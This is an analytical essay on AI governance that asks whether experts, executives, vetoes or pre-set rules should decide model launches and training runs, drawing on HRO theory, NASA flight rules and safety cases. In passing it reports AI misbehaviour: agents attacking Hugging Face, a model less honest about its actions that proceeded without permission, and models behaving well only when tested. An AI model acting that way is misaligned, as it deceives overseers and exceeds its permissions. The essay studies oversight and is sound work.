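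Deference to expertise may not need every condition under which researchers observed it. The aircraft carriers they studied were all afloat, but nobody thinks deference needs water. To show that it depends on some condition, the critics have to explain what goes wrong without it. They can do this for the condition that goals are agreed, because an expert on landing aircraft has no special claim to say how much a landing is worth. It is harder to do for the condition that experts have solid technical knowledge. An evaluator who only half understands a new model probably still understands it better than the chief executive does, so general ignorance is not a reason to prefer the executive's judgment.

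HRO researchers disagree about whether knowledge in HROs was nearly complete. Weick and Sutcliffe describe HROs as coping with imperfect understanding, and one of Rochlin's criteria is that an HRO can foresee its circumstances only in outline. Perhaps both descriptions are right, if crews knew their machines thoroughly but could not know what the weather or other people would do. If so, an AI developer lacks the thorough knowledge of its machine that a carrier crew has, because it can't fully predict the machine either.

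A more serious difficulty is that these conditions do not separate launches from operations. When the loss spiked during the training of OPT-175B, a new model, Meta's engineers had to find out as they went which adjustments would rescue it. If deference needs stable processes and nearly complete knowledge, it does not fit that anomaly either, although handling such anomalies is the work at an AI developer that most resembles work on a flight deck. Anyone who wants to keep deference for anomalies but reject it for launches therefore has to rely mainly on the condition about goals.

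### The dispute over NASA

Arjen Boin and Paul Schulman, himself an early HRO researcher, make a stronger claim. In *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture* (2008), they argue that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board misread and misapplied HRO research when it used HRO theory to describe the culture NASA ought to have. They conclude that NASA's human spaceflight programs have never been a high-reliability organization and could not be one. They propose a separate framework for judging what they call reliability-seeking organizations.

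The words "could not be" make this more than a complaint about NASA's performance. Rochlin's criteria help explain why it might be true. An HRO cannot easily trade safety for capacity, and it hesitates to learn by trial and error. A program that grounded the shuttle until engineers had resolved the problem behind every waiver would probably never have flown. So NASA's managers traded safety for capacity whenever they launched, and they learned about the vehicle by flying it. They could have met the standard of air-traffic control only by not launching. An AI developer is in a similar position, since it learns a good deal about a model only after people start using it.

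Todd La Porte, one of the founders of HRO research, had been more hopeful two years earlier. *Institutional Issues for Continued Space Exploration* (La Porte, 2006) listed the traits of HROs as qualities that NASA's managers and overseers could seek. La Porte also thought that people inside and outside the space program largely agreed about how serious a failure would be, which is hard to reconcile with the screensaver. But he was imagining NASA two or three decades in the future, with close to twenty launches a year, some of them commercial, and a traffic-control system for space. HRO theory might fit an organization that launches every two or three weeks quite well, because such an organization is running an operation. A developer that makes a few major releases a year is closer to the shuttle program.

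Boin and Schulman's argument does not establish a category error about deference. They object to using the whole theory as a benchmark, but a company that could never be an HRO might still do better if its managers listened to the engineer who is worried about foam. Their verdict also covers all of human spaceflight, including mission control, where people handle anomalies in flight, so it does not separate operations from launches, as the category-error view requires.

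More recently, Schulman (2022) used the COVID-19 pandemic to suggest that uncertainty may make reliability the wrong standard altogether in some areas of management and policy. Reliability means making very few errors, which presumably requires being able to recognize them. If a developer cannot yet say what a mistaken release would look like, it makes little sense to ask which of its staff would make the fewest mistakes.

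### Mindfulness at the top and at the front line

HRO scholars have also distinguished between what leaders do and what front-line staff do. *Organizational Mindfulness and Mindful Organizing* (Vogus and Sutcliffe, 2012), a response to a study by Ray, Baker and Plowman, separates the two concepts in its title and considers where each matters most. Organizational mindfulness is strategic and mainly the job of top managers, who decide which threats the organization watches for and build its capacity to respond. Mindful organizing is what front-line staff do together from hour to hour when they notice a discrepancy, compare notes and pass the problem to someone who can deal with it.

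Deference to expertise belongs most naturally to mindful organizing, because it concerns how colleagues pass a problem among themselves. On that reading, a chief executive who wants to be mindful about a launch should make sure that bad news reaches her and that evaluators have the time and access they need, but she does not have to let them make the decision.

This only partly supports the category-error view. Vogus and Sutcliffe were trying to reconcile the two ideas, and did not argue that leaders should never defer. Sutcliffe takes a broader view in a later chapter, which Roberts summarizes. She counts flexible decision structures that "migrate problems to pockets of expertise" among the processes of mindful organizing, and holds that these processes operate at several levels of an organization.

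### Who may accept a risk

Suppose evaluators correctly told an AI company that releasing a model would raise the chance of a serious cyberattack next year from 2 percent to 3 percent. The argument from values is that the company would still have to decide whether the model's benefits were worth the extra risk, and knowing more about cyberattacks would not settle that.

Alvin Weinberg, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called such questions "trans-scientific" because they involve moral, philosophical and political matters as well as technical ones. Dulac and colleagues adopt his term and write that engineers can inform the answers but cannot give definitive ones.

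Specialists on a flight deck seldom have to decide how much risk to accept, because others have already decided. Dulac and colleagues note that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate compared with many other risky activities. The Navy accepts that rate so that it has pilots who can land at sea, and its planners may accept a higher one in a war. An AI company makes this kind of trade-off when it decides whether to launch a model.

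Theorists of civilian control of the military have taken this argument furthest, because generals know more about war than most of the politicians who command them. Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) proposed that politicians choose the ends and then let officers pursue them as professionals, without interference.

Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) rejected that division. Cohen studied Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, who questioned their commanders closely about military detail and were willing to overrule them. He called the relationship an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly and keep speaking, but the politician has the final word. All four leaders won their wars, so his evidence has the same weakness as much HRO research, which also selects successes.

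Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) gives a stronger reason for the arrangement. Officers can estimate how dangerous an enemy is, but civilians should decide how much danger the country accepts. Civilians, in Feaver's phrase, have "a right to be wrong". Their authority comes from the voters, who gave the president the job and can take it away, rather than from better judgment. A general should therefore give advice and then obey, even when the general is right and the president is mistaken.

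If launching an AI model is like this, then applying deference to expertise to it is a category error. Deference to expertise gives authority to the person who knows most, while Feaver gives it to the person who answers to the public, and learning more doesn't make anyone publicly accountable. At an AI developer, the evaluators would describe the danger as frankly as they could, and the accountable decision-maker would decide, against their advice if necessary.

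Under Cohen's version, that person would also have to know enough to challenge the evaluators' methods and notice what they had not tested. An executive who reads a one-page summary and signs it has the final word without having had the dialogue.

### Replies to the category-error view

Defenders of a broad principle can point out that HRO researchers have themselves applied their ideas to other settings. Roberts and C. Libuser published "From Bhopal to banking" in 1993, and La Porte cites it when he says that people now seek highly reliable operations where the danger is financial and the fear is of "institutional, not physical, death". Roberts counts Volkswagen's emissions scandal among recent failures to operate reliably, although it was a deception the company kept up for years rather than an anomaly on a screen. She also reports Sutcliffe's view that mindful organizing is increasingly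 important for all organizations, and for innovation as well as reliability.

These writers evidently saw no category error in what they were doing, but people can misapply their own theory. La Porte also offered NASA a version of deference with a limit on when it applies. His list of traits ties decentralized authority to "intense, high-tempo operational demands", and he says that command from the top is clearest in routine times. He warns readers to generalize with care, since the findings rest mainly on three types of organization.

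A stronger reply is that launches raise factual questions, such as whether the model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, whether its safeguards hold up against a determined attacker, and whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. A company's specialists are more likely to answer these correctly than its executives are. Feaver's division leaves the estimate of the danger to the people who understand it. An executive who overrules her staff on whether the safeguards work, simply because she wants them to, is making a factual mistake, and calling it a judgment about values does not excuse it.

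Facts and values are harder to separate than this suggests. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis, because how much evidence they need depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Anthropic faced this problem when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. The evidence left some doubt, and someone had to decide how much was tolerable. If evaluators decide that alone, they settle part of the value question and present it as a finding, but if executives decide it, they can set aside an awkward finding by asking for more proof.

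The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need only say how probable a hypothesis is and can let others decide whether to act on it. An evaluation team could do the same by reporting probabilities instead of verdicts. This would help, though the team would still have to judge when it had tested enough to report anything.

The analogy with civilian control is weakest for the person in charge. Feaver's civilians have a right to be wrong because the public elected them. The public did not elect the chief executive of an AI company, and most of the people whom a bad launch would hurt have no connection with the company. She has legal authority to act for the company and its directors can dismiss her, but neither fact entitles her to accept risks for everybody else. The argument from values is therefore a reason not to leave the whole decision to the evaluators,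 but it doesn't give the executive a better claim to make it.

Anyone who takes the argument seriously has to look outside the company for someone to make these decisions. Leveson and colleagues say that decisions about acceptable risk require ways to reach consensus among stakeholder groups, some less powerful or more vulnerable than others. La Porte lists strong outside watchers as a characteristic of HROs. The laboratory employees who signed the open letter of July 2026 also turned to a government, but their reason was competition. Until a public body takes on these decisions, people inside the companies will keep making them, and an executive at least has a post for which others can hold her accountable.

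Fast operations also involve value judgments. An engineer who halts a training run is weighing the company's money and schedule against a danger she cannot yet measure. If she has the authority to do this alone, it is because her managers already agreed to err on the side of false alarms, much as the Navy did when it let any sailor stop flight operations and explain afterwards.

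## The view that experts should be able to block but not to approve

A sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop flight operations but has no authority to order the next launch. An AI developer could give its specialists the same kind of veto. The team that wants to release a model or start a training run would have to make the case for it. These specialists would review the plan independently and could block it but not approve it. If none of them blocked it, an accountable decision-maker, usually the chief executive, would decide whether to approve it.

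Letting experts block but not approve meets part of the objection from values. Reviewers with a veto do not decide that a model's benefits justify its dangers, because a model they pass still needs the executive's approval. The executive, in turn, cannot release a model because she believes its safeguards work when the people who tested them say they don't. But she loses the right, which Feaver gives elected civilians, to go ahead against expert advice. A company could limit this loss by letting reviewers block only on stated factual grounds, for example that nobody has shown the safeguards can withstand a determined attacker.

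Without a veto, experts can only warn. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives ignored them, according to Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*. NASA engineers have a formal route for taking a dissent to higher managers, which is stronger than an email but weaker than a veto.

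### The error arithmetic of vetoes

The formal argument for splitting the decision comes from an economics paper, Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz's *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which compares two ways of choosing projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two people approve it in turn. In a polyarchy, a project that one person turns down can go to somebody else, so a single approval is enough. Because people make mistakes, a hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also fewer good ones. Which does better depends on what share of the projects are good and on how much it costs to accept a bad project or reject a good one.

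Suppose three reviewers judge a model independently, and each has a 20 percent chance of passing an unsafe model and a 10 percent chance of rejecting a safe one. If all three must approve, an unsafe model gets through only when all three are wrong, which happens 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But the reviewers also block a safe model 27.1 percent of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), because any one of them can wrongly reject it. If a single approval is enough, an unsafe model gets through unless all three reject it, which means it gets through 48.8 percent of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

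| Rule | Chance that an unsafe model gets through | Chance that a safe model does not |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three may approve | 48.8% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must approve | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 27.1% |

Giving each reviewer a veto makes sense only if a bad launch is much worse than a missed good one. If one model in ten is unsafe, then out of a hundred models, a two-out-of-three vote lets through about one unsafe model and stops two or three safe ones. Individual vetoes let through almost no unsafe models but stop about 24 safe ones. The stricter rule therefore stops about 23 extra safe releases for every extra unsafe one it prevents. Someone who thinks a release could contribute to a catastrophe will gladly accept that tradeoff, but it would be absurd for a minor update to a customer-service chatbot.

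C. F. Larry Heimann applied this kind of reasoning to NASA in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993), about the shuttle that broke apart after its launch in 1986. The political scientist Martin Landau had argued that duplication makes government agencies more reliable, because if one office fails another can do its work. Heimann pointed out that an agency like NASA can fail either by launching a shuttle it should have held back or by holding back one it should have launched. Offices in series, which must all agree, protect against the bad launch, while offices in parallel, any of which can act, protect against the needless delay. Adding safety reviewers at an AI developer therefore makes a bad launch less likely if they must all agree, but more likely if a product manager who gets a no from one reviewer can ask another.

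The figures in the table also assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently, and reviewers at one company often won't. Suppose that all three rely on the same tests, and that one unsafe model in ten behaves well whenever it detects a test. All three reviewers will pass such a model. Each reviewer can still have an overall error rate of 20 percent, but the chance that all three pass an unsafe model rises from 0.8 percent to just over 10 percent. Adding reviewers cannot bring it below 10 percent unless they look at something different, such as the model's internal workings or its training records.

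Reviewers may also share a blind spot because they use the same tools. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident acknowledged that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents," whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Three review teams that gave this work to the same AI model could easily overlook the same things.

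### The unilateralist's curse

A veto inside one company does not stop other companies from going ahead. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Several well-meaning people can each take an action that would affect everyone, but each misjudges its value a little. If each relies on her own judgment, the action happens as soon as the most optimistic of them thinks it is worthwhile, even if the rest correctly believe it would do harm. The more people who could act, the more likely this becomes.

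Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model would do net harm, and that developers' estimates of its value are normally distributed around the true value, with a standard deviation equal to the size of the harm. A single developer would wrongly think the release worthwhile about 16 percent of the time. If five developers judge independently, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is about 58 percent. The companies are in the same position as the reviewers in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy.

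Bostrom and his co-authors propose that people in this position should be slower to act than their own judgment suggests. They can share and discuss information with the others. They can lower their own estimate of the action's value, since that estimate only makes a difference when everyone else is more pessimistic. Or they can go along with the group even when they think it is mistaken, which is close to giving the others a veto. No AI company has offered its competitors a veto.

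The reverse of this argument counts against vetoes. If any one reviewer can block a launch, the most pessimistic reviewer decides, and the company will block good models more often than it should.

### Putting the burden of proof on the proposer

A reviewer often cannot tell whether a model is safe. If a launch goes ahead unless she finds a fault, the company benefits from giving her little time and data. A safety case reverses this incentive by requiring the company to argue, with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use.

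Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe how AI developers could borrow the safety case method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The starting assumption is that a system is unsafe unless someone argues convincingly that it is safe. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and decision-makers such as a board or a regulator then use it to decide. The veto arrangement has the same three roles but gives the reviewer the power to block, whereas Buhl and colleagues' reviewer only informs the decision.

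Their sketch of a case has four parts:

- **Objectives** state what "safe enough" means. In the sketch, the yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths has to be below one in ten million.
- **Arguments** explain why the model meets them. The simplest is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried.
- **Evidence** supports the arguments, for example test results and reports from outside specialists who tried to misuse the model.
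- **Scope** gives the conditions under which the argument holds. The sketch allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software, after which the developer has to write a new case.

Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case like this would be sufficient even for a near-term system. But they ask a developer to show why following its own safety policy keeps the risk acceptable, not just that it followed the policy. Developers' published policies can leave out that explanation. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had included a similar requirement for risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison posted on LessWrong, quotes the policy as requiring an "affirmative case" that the company had identified the most immediate of these risks and reduced them to acceptable levels.

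It is uncertain how well safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues report that users mostly consider them effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. Critics say that a good case is very hard to write or review, so a weak one may give false assurance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about what a case for frontier AI should contain as still "nascent".

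The scope may be the hardest part of the argument to write for a general-purpose model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and what they connect it to. They also found that most organizations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. A developer without such a list will struggle to state the conditions under which its argument holds.

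Ziosi and colleagues place deployment decisions in the stage they call risk evaluation, after someone has estimated how likely and how severe the harm is. The stage also includes deciding which risks are acceptable. That order suits a split decision, in which reviewers can reject the estimate and the accountable decision-maker judges what the company should do about the risk. But Ziosi and colleagues list unsolved problems and deliberately propose no solutions, so they don't say who should hold a veto.

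A case for a training run is harder still to make, because the developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet. It has to argue from earlier models and from its ability to contain and monitor the new one. Buhl and colleagues mention training only as a further use of the method.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI took up the idea for training runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

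The guidelines give several senior leaders a veto, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. First, someone outside the team that wrote the safety case must look for holes in the argument, assess the risk separately and write a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can stop the run alone. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause every run it affects.

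The three reviewers each hold a veto, as in the worked example, but they are unlikely to be independent because they read the same case and work for the same chief executive. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that research heads and vice-presidents should answer for the safety case and for any incident, and that both should count in their performance reviews. One of the vetoes may therefore belong to a leader whose own department wants the run. The dissent report probably reduces shared errors more than a fourth executive would, because its author's job is to examine what the others did not.

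The guidelines also leave out deployment, the decision most people have in mind when they talk about a veto. They cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, does cover deployment. It says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use inside the company and another before release. But it says only that the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee "may" review and oversee these judgments, so a model could presumably move on without either of them reviewing it.

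According to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI did cancel a release that autumn, after internal tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. This shows that safety staff can stop a release when the chief executive agrees with them. Altman described the decision as a normal part of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A veto matters when the chief executive wants to go ahead, so the case is little evidence of whether OpenAI would respect one.

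### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Reviewers can also come from outside a company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company with access much like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Later that month the two companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit, it is voluntary and has no legal force, although President Trump called it "morally binding".

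Neither the pledges nor the accord gives outsiders a veto. The evaluators get access and some freedom to publish.

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong, and independence, which rules out holding equity in the company. Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six-person team has company hardware, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR can say publicly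 whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, conducts narrow reviews and needs permission to publish the results.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison holds for access, but a bank's inspectors work for an authority that can order the bank to stop an activity. METR has to rely on what readers do with its reports.

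OpenAI's program, which it announced on 16 November, is narrower. It involves four organizations:

- **Apollo Research** has placed six people at the company for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that the team may explain the limits on its work in public.
- **METR** examines misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI concedes that this is less than METR had proposed.
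- **Transluce** has six weeks to review the company's own alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- **Goodfire** studies the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics said that this was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. In the same report, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people beyond the pre-approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four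 firms* quotes the company as saying the assessments support its commitments under the accord. That may well be true, because those commitments are weaker than what Altman asked for.

Two of the terms matter for anyone who wants to give evaluators a veto. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A reviewer who sees only what the company chooses to show her can block only on those grounds. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results inform decisions to release models, which would be much closer to a launch reviewer's work.

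Governments could hold a veto too, but OpenAI's proposals have stopped short of one. In September it urged the United States to lead on technical standards that would not automatically create licensing, mandatory reviews before release or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later proposed that companies should have to show adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed capability limit. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but someone would still need the authority to reject that proof. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

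### How a veto can fail

A veto may become less effective the more it is used. In the worked example, where one model in ten is unsafe, a single reviewer blocks 17 models in a hundred, and nine of those are safe. Three such reviewers, each with a veto, would together block about 34 in a hundred, of which about 24 are safe. Executives would soon suspect that most vetoes stopped a good product, and nobody would see the accidents that the others prevented. A reviewer who knows this will save her veto for the worst cases, or bargain by letting one model through in return for a month's extra testing on the next. Each bargain may be reasonable, but the low error rate for unsafe models assumed that reviewers judge every model on its merits.

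A reviewer employed by the company can also be fired. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, and the researchers warned that the firings could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. The company says that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Whoever is right, a veto-holder would be safer if the chief executive could not fire her without someone else's approval.

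Repeated attempts also weaken a veto. If a reviewer has a 20 percent chance of approving an unsafe model each time she judges it afresh, a team that can submit it up to three times has a 48.8 percent chance of getting it through. The chance would be the same with three independent reviewers, any one of whom could approve it. A company that allows teams to resubmit should therefore ask what has changed in the model or the evidence since the last refusal.

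The opposite worry is that one stubborn reviewer could block a model that would do a lot of good. The parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth let any deputy void a whole session's legislation, and foreign powers paid deputies to do it. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only one session passed any laws. An AI company's reviewers would be fewer and better informed, but a competitor or a government might still want to influence one of them.

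To reduce this danger, a veto could lapse after a month unless a second reviewer supports it, or the team could appeal to another independent panel. The company could also require only two approvals out of three, which lets more unsafe models through but blocks about a tenth as many safe ones. The harm from a mistaken block depends on how long it lasts, and recently that has not been very long. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra soon after GPT-6 Astra, and when it cancelled that release, it hoped to train later models from the same base. But a rival may use the time to catch up, so an executive will still see a month's delay as a loss.

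The most serious objection is that people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that the system is safe. *Unsafe at any AUC* recounts that when Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX 8, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. The subsystem differed in important ways in the new aircraft, nobody explained the differences to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. In Buhl and colleagues' terms, Boeing's argument was out of scope.

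A full safety case can go wrong in the same way. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the key dangers because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was "safe anyway". The project's independent adviser did not catch the failings either.

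OpenAI's dissent report should help here, because its author has to look for what the training team left out. But she works for the same company, and according to the Chinese reports on the guidelines, she can only make the team respond. If she convinces none of the three executives, the run goes ahead.

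## The view that the decision should be made in advance by rule

A reviewer with a veto has to decide at a bad time, when the model is finished, the launch date is close and a competitor has just released something similar. Some people conclude that the company should decide months earlier, by adopting a rule of the form "if we observe this, we do that", rather than leave the decision to anyone at launch, whatever their rank or expertise. Staff would then only have to establish whether the condition holds.

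NASA has set rules for its flights in advance since its first crewed missions, and its rule books show who writes these rules and how much they leave undecided.

### How NASA writes its flight rules

Apollo's mission rules were agreements about what to do when something went wrong in flight. According to Keyser (1974), in *Apollo Experience Report*, NASA's managers, the astronauts, the flight controllers, the program offices and the contractors who built the spacecraft were all parties to them. The rules also settled who had authority to act, because a delay while people work out who is in charge "can be just as disastrous as the wrong action."

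NASA headquarters set the policy for preparing and reviewing the rules. The flight director, who runs mission control during a flight, wrote general guidelines with his staff and superiors. Then each flight controller wrote the detailed rules for his own specialty, using test results and data from the people who knew the equipment. About three months before launch, controllers and astronauts began trying the rules out in simulated flights. They often found there was too little time or data to apply a rule, so they rewrote it and tried again, and they kept doing this until lift-off.

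The experts did not always agree. While planning Apollo 11's descent to the Moon, NASA found that for some landing sites the ground would lose the lander's telemetry, the instrument readings it sent by radio, between 50,000 and 20,000 feet. The contractors proposed changes to the lander, but the program office rejected them because of weight, schedule and cost. The astronauts thought a voice link would be enough, while the flight controllers wanted every signal throughout. The astronauts eventually agreed to turn the lander if necessary to keep the link, and simulations showed that controllers could manage with gaps as long as they had enough data for each decision to continue. They settled on a rule that the crew would abort if it lost all telemetry early in the final descent, but would land if it lost telemetry close to the surface.

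NASA also recorded the reasoning behind each rule. Kranz and Covington explain in *Flight Control in the Apollo Program* why the right response to a failed system changed five minutes into the final descent. No one could have worked this out from scratch while the lander was coming down. Until then, the crew should abort, because the descent engine could carry them back to orbit. After that it would not have enough fuel, so unless the failure threatened the landing or their survival, they should land, spend two hours finding out what was wrong, and take off in the way everyone had practised.

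### What people could still decide on the day

The stated aim of NASA's *Apollo Flight Mission Rules* (1969) for Apollo 11 was to minimize "real-time rationalization" when something unexpected happened. NASA probably meant only reasoning a problem through. With AI launches, people worry about rationalization in its other sense, finding good reasons for what one already wants to do.

The rules left individuals a good deal of power, mostly to stop the launch or the flight. Nine people, including the commander and the launch director, could ask for a hold in the countdown within their own areas. Three people in mission control could send the crew an abort request after the rocket had cleared the tower, and the commander could do whatever he thought essential for the crew's safety. But only the mission director could scrub the launch, and he also had the main authority to downgrade an item on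 the mandatory list, after hearing from the program managers, the launch director and the flight director. Kranz and Covington add that the flight director could take any action necessary to complete the mission successfully, so the rules did not bind him strictly.

Astronauts practised lunar landings in a jet-powered trainer. NASA's *Mission Rules* (1969) for that vehicle allowed the pilot to end any manoeuvre, or the whole flight, if he felt it was unsafe. Nobody could add a manoeuvre during the flight, because nobody would have reviewed it.

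Launch commit criteria apply the same method to the launch itself. The National Academies' *Proposed Weather Factors Governing Launch Commit Criteria and Flight Rules* reproduces a draft for the space shuttle from 1988, two years after NASA launched Challenger on a cold morning and lost it. Under the draft, NASA would not launch if the temperature had been below 37°F for more than half an hour in a wind of five knots or more, or below 47°F in calmer air. For lightning, the launch weather officer needed "clear and convincing evidence" that the flight would stay within the limits, so doubt counted against launching. A "good sense rule" also let the launch director hold the countdown for unstable weather that broke no limit.

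A rule like this connects a planned decision to an operational one, because people write and debate it over months and a controller then applies it in seconds. Experts still influence the outcome, but they do so earlier, when others have time to disagree. During the operation, the controller doesn't need to ask whose rank or knowledge should count unless something happens that no rule covers.

According to Keyser, NASA had analysed about 80 percent of the problems in Apollo's flights beforehand and written down what to do about them. The figure is NASA's own and includes small problems as well as large ones, and Keyser doesn't explain how they were counted. It supports the claim that engineers can foresee most failures of a machine they know well, but a developer would need to know more than that about an AI model.

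### If-then commitments at AI companies

AI companies took up the idea in 2023. That September METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that developers adopt responsible scaling policies, stating which capabilities they could handle safely with their existing protections and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. Anthropic published the first such policy the same month. It defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and committed the company to pause if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its safety procedures. Under the first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, the company would not release a model that still rated above "Medium" after safeguards, or continue developing one that still rated "Critical". In May 2024 Google DeepMind published its own framework, and sixteen companies promised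 at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Holden Karnofsky explained the general form of such rules in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. His main example was that if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, then its developer must make sure consumers can't easily get it to do so. He argued that people who disagree about how soon such a capability will arrive can still agree now on what to do if it does. Sceptics give up little by agreeing, since they think the condition may never be met.

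A rule set in advance also offers an answer to the argument from values, which NASA's engineers had less need of. A company can decide how much danger to accept, with outsiders commenting, before anyone knows which product the decision will delay. Later the evaluators only have to establish whether a model has a given capability, which is mostly a factual question. In established risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, organizations also set their criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage, before they identify or analyse any particular risk.

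All three companies' policies have since moved away from flat prohibitions towards written arguments, such as Google DeepMind's safety cases and Anthropic's Risk Reports. OpenAI still attaches consequences to its thresholds, but it asks only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That standard is harder to apply than a minimum temperature, because people can agree on a thermometer reading but may well disagree about whether a safeguard is sufficient.

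### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic's rewritten policy, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The newsletter Transformer titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses*.

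A serious argument for the change is that if a company without a lead stops, another will develop the dangerous capability at about the same time, and the company that stopped will have less influence over what happens next. The employees who signed the open letter that July gave much the same reason for going to the government.

Anthropic already had competitors when it made its original pledge in 2023. The case for deciding early is that people judge better before the sacrifices are close, and on that view the original pledge should carry more weight than the revision. Anthropic could reply that it had since learned that its rivals had not bound themselves in the same way and that no government had made them do so. The answer matters a good deal for the whole approach, because a rule that its author may revise whenever it learns something new differs little from deciding at the time.

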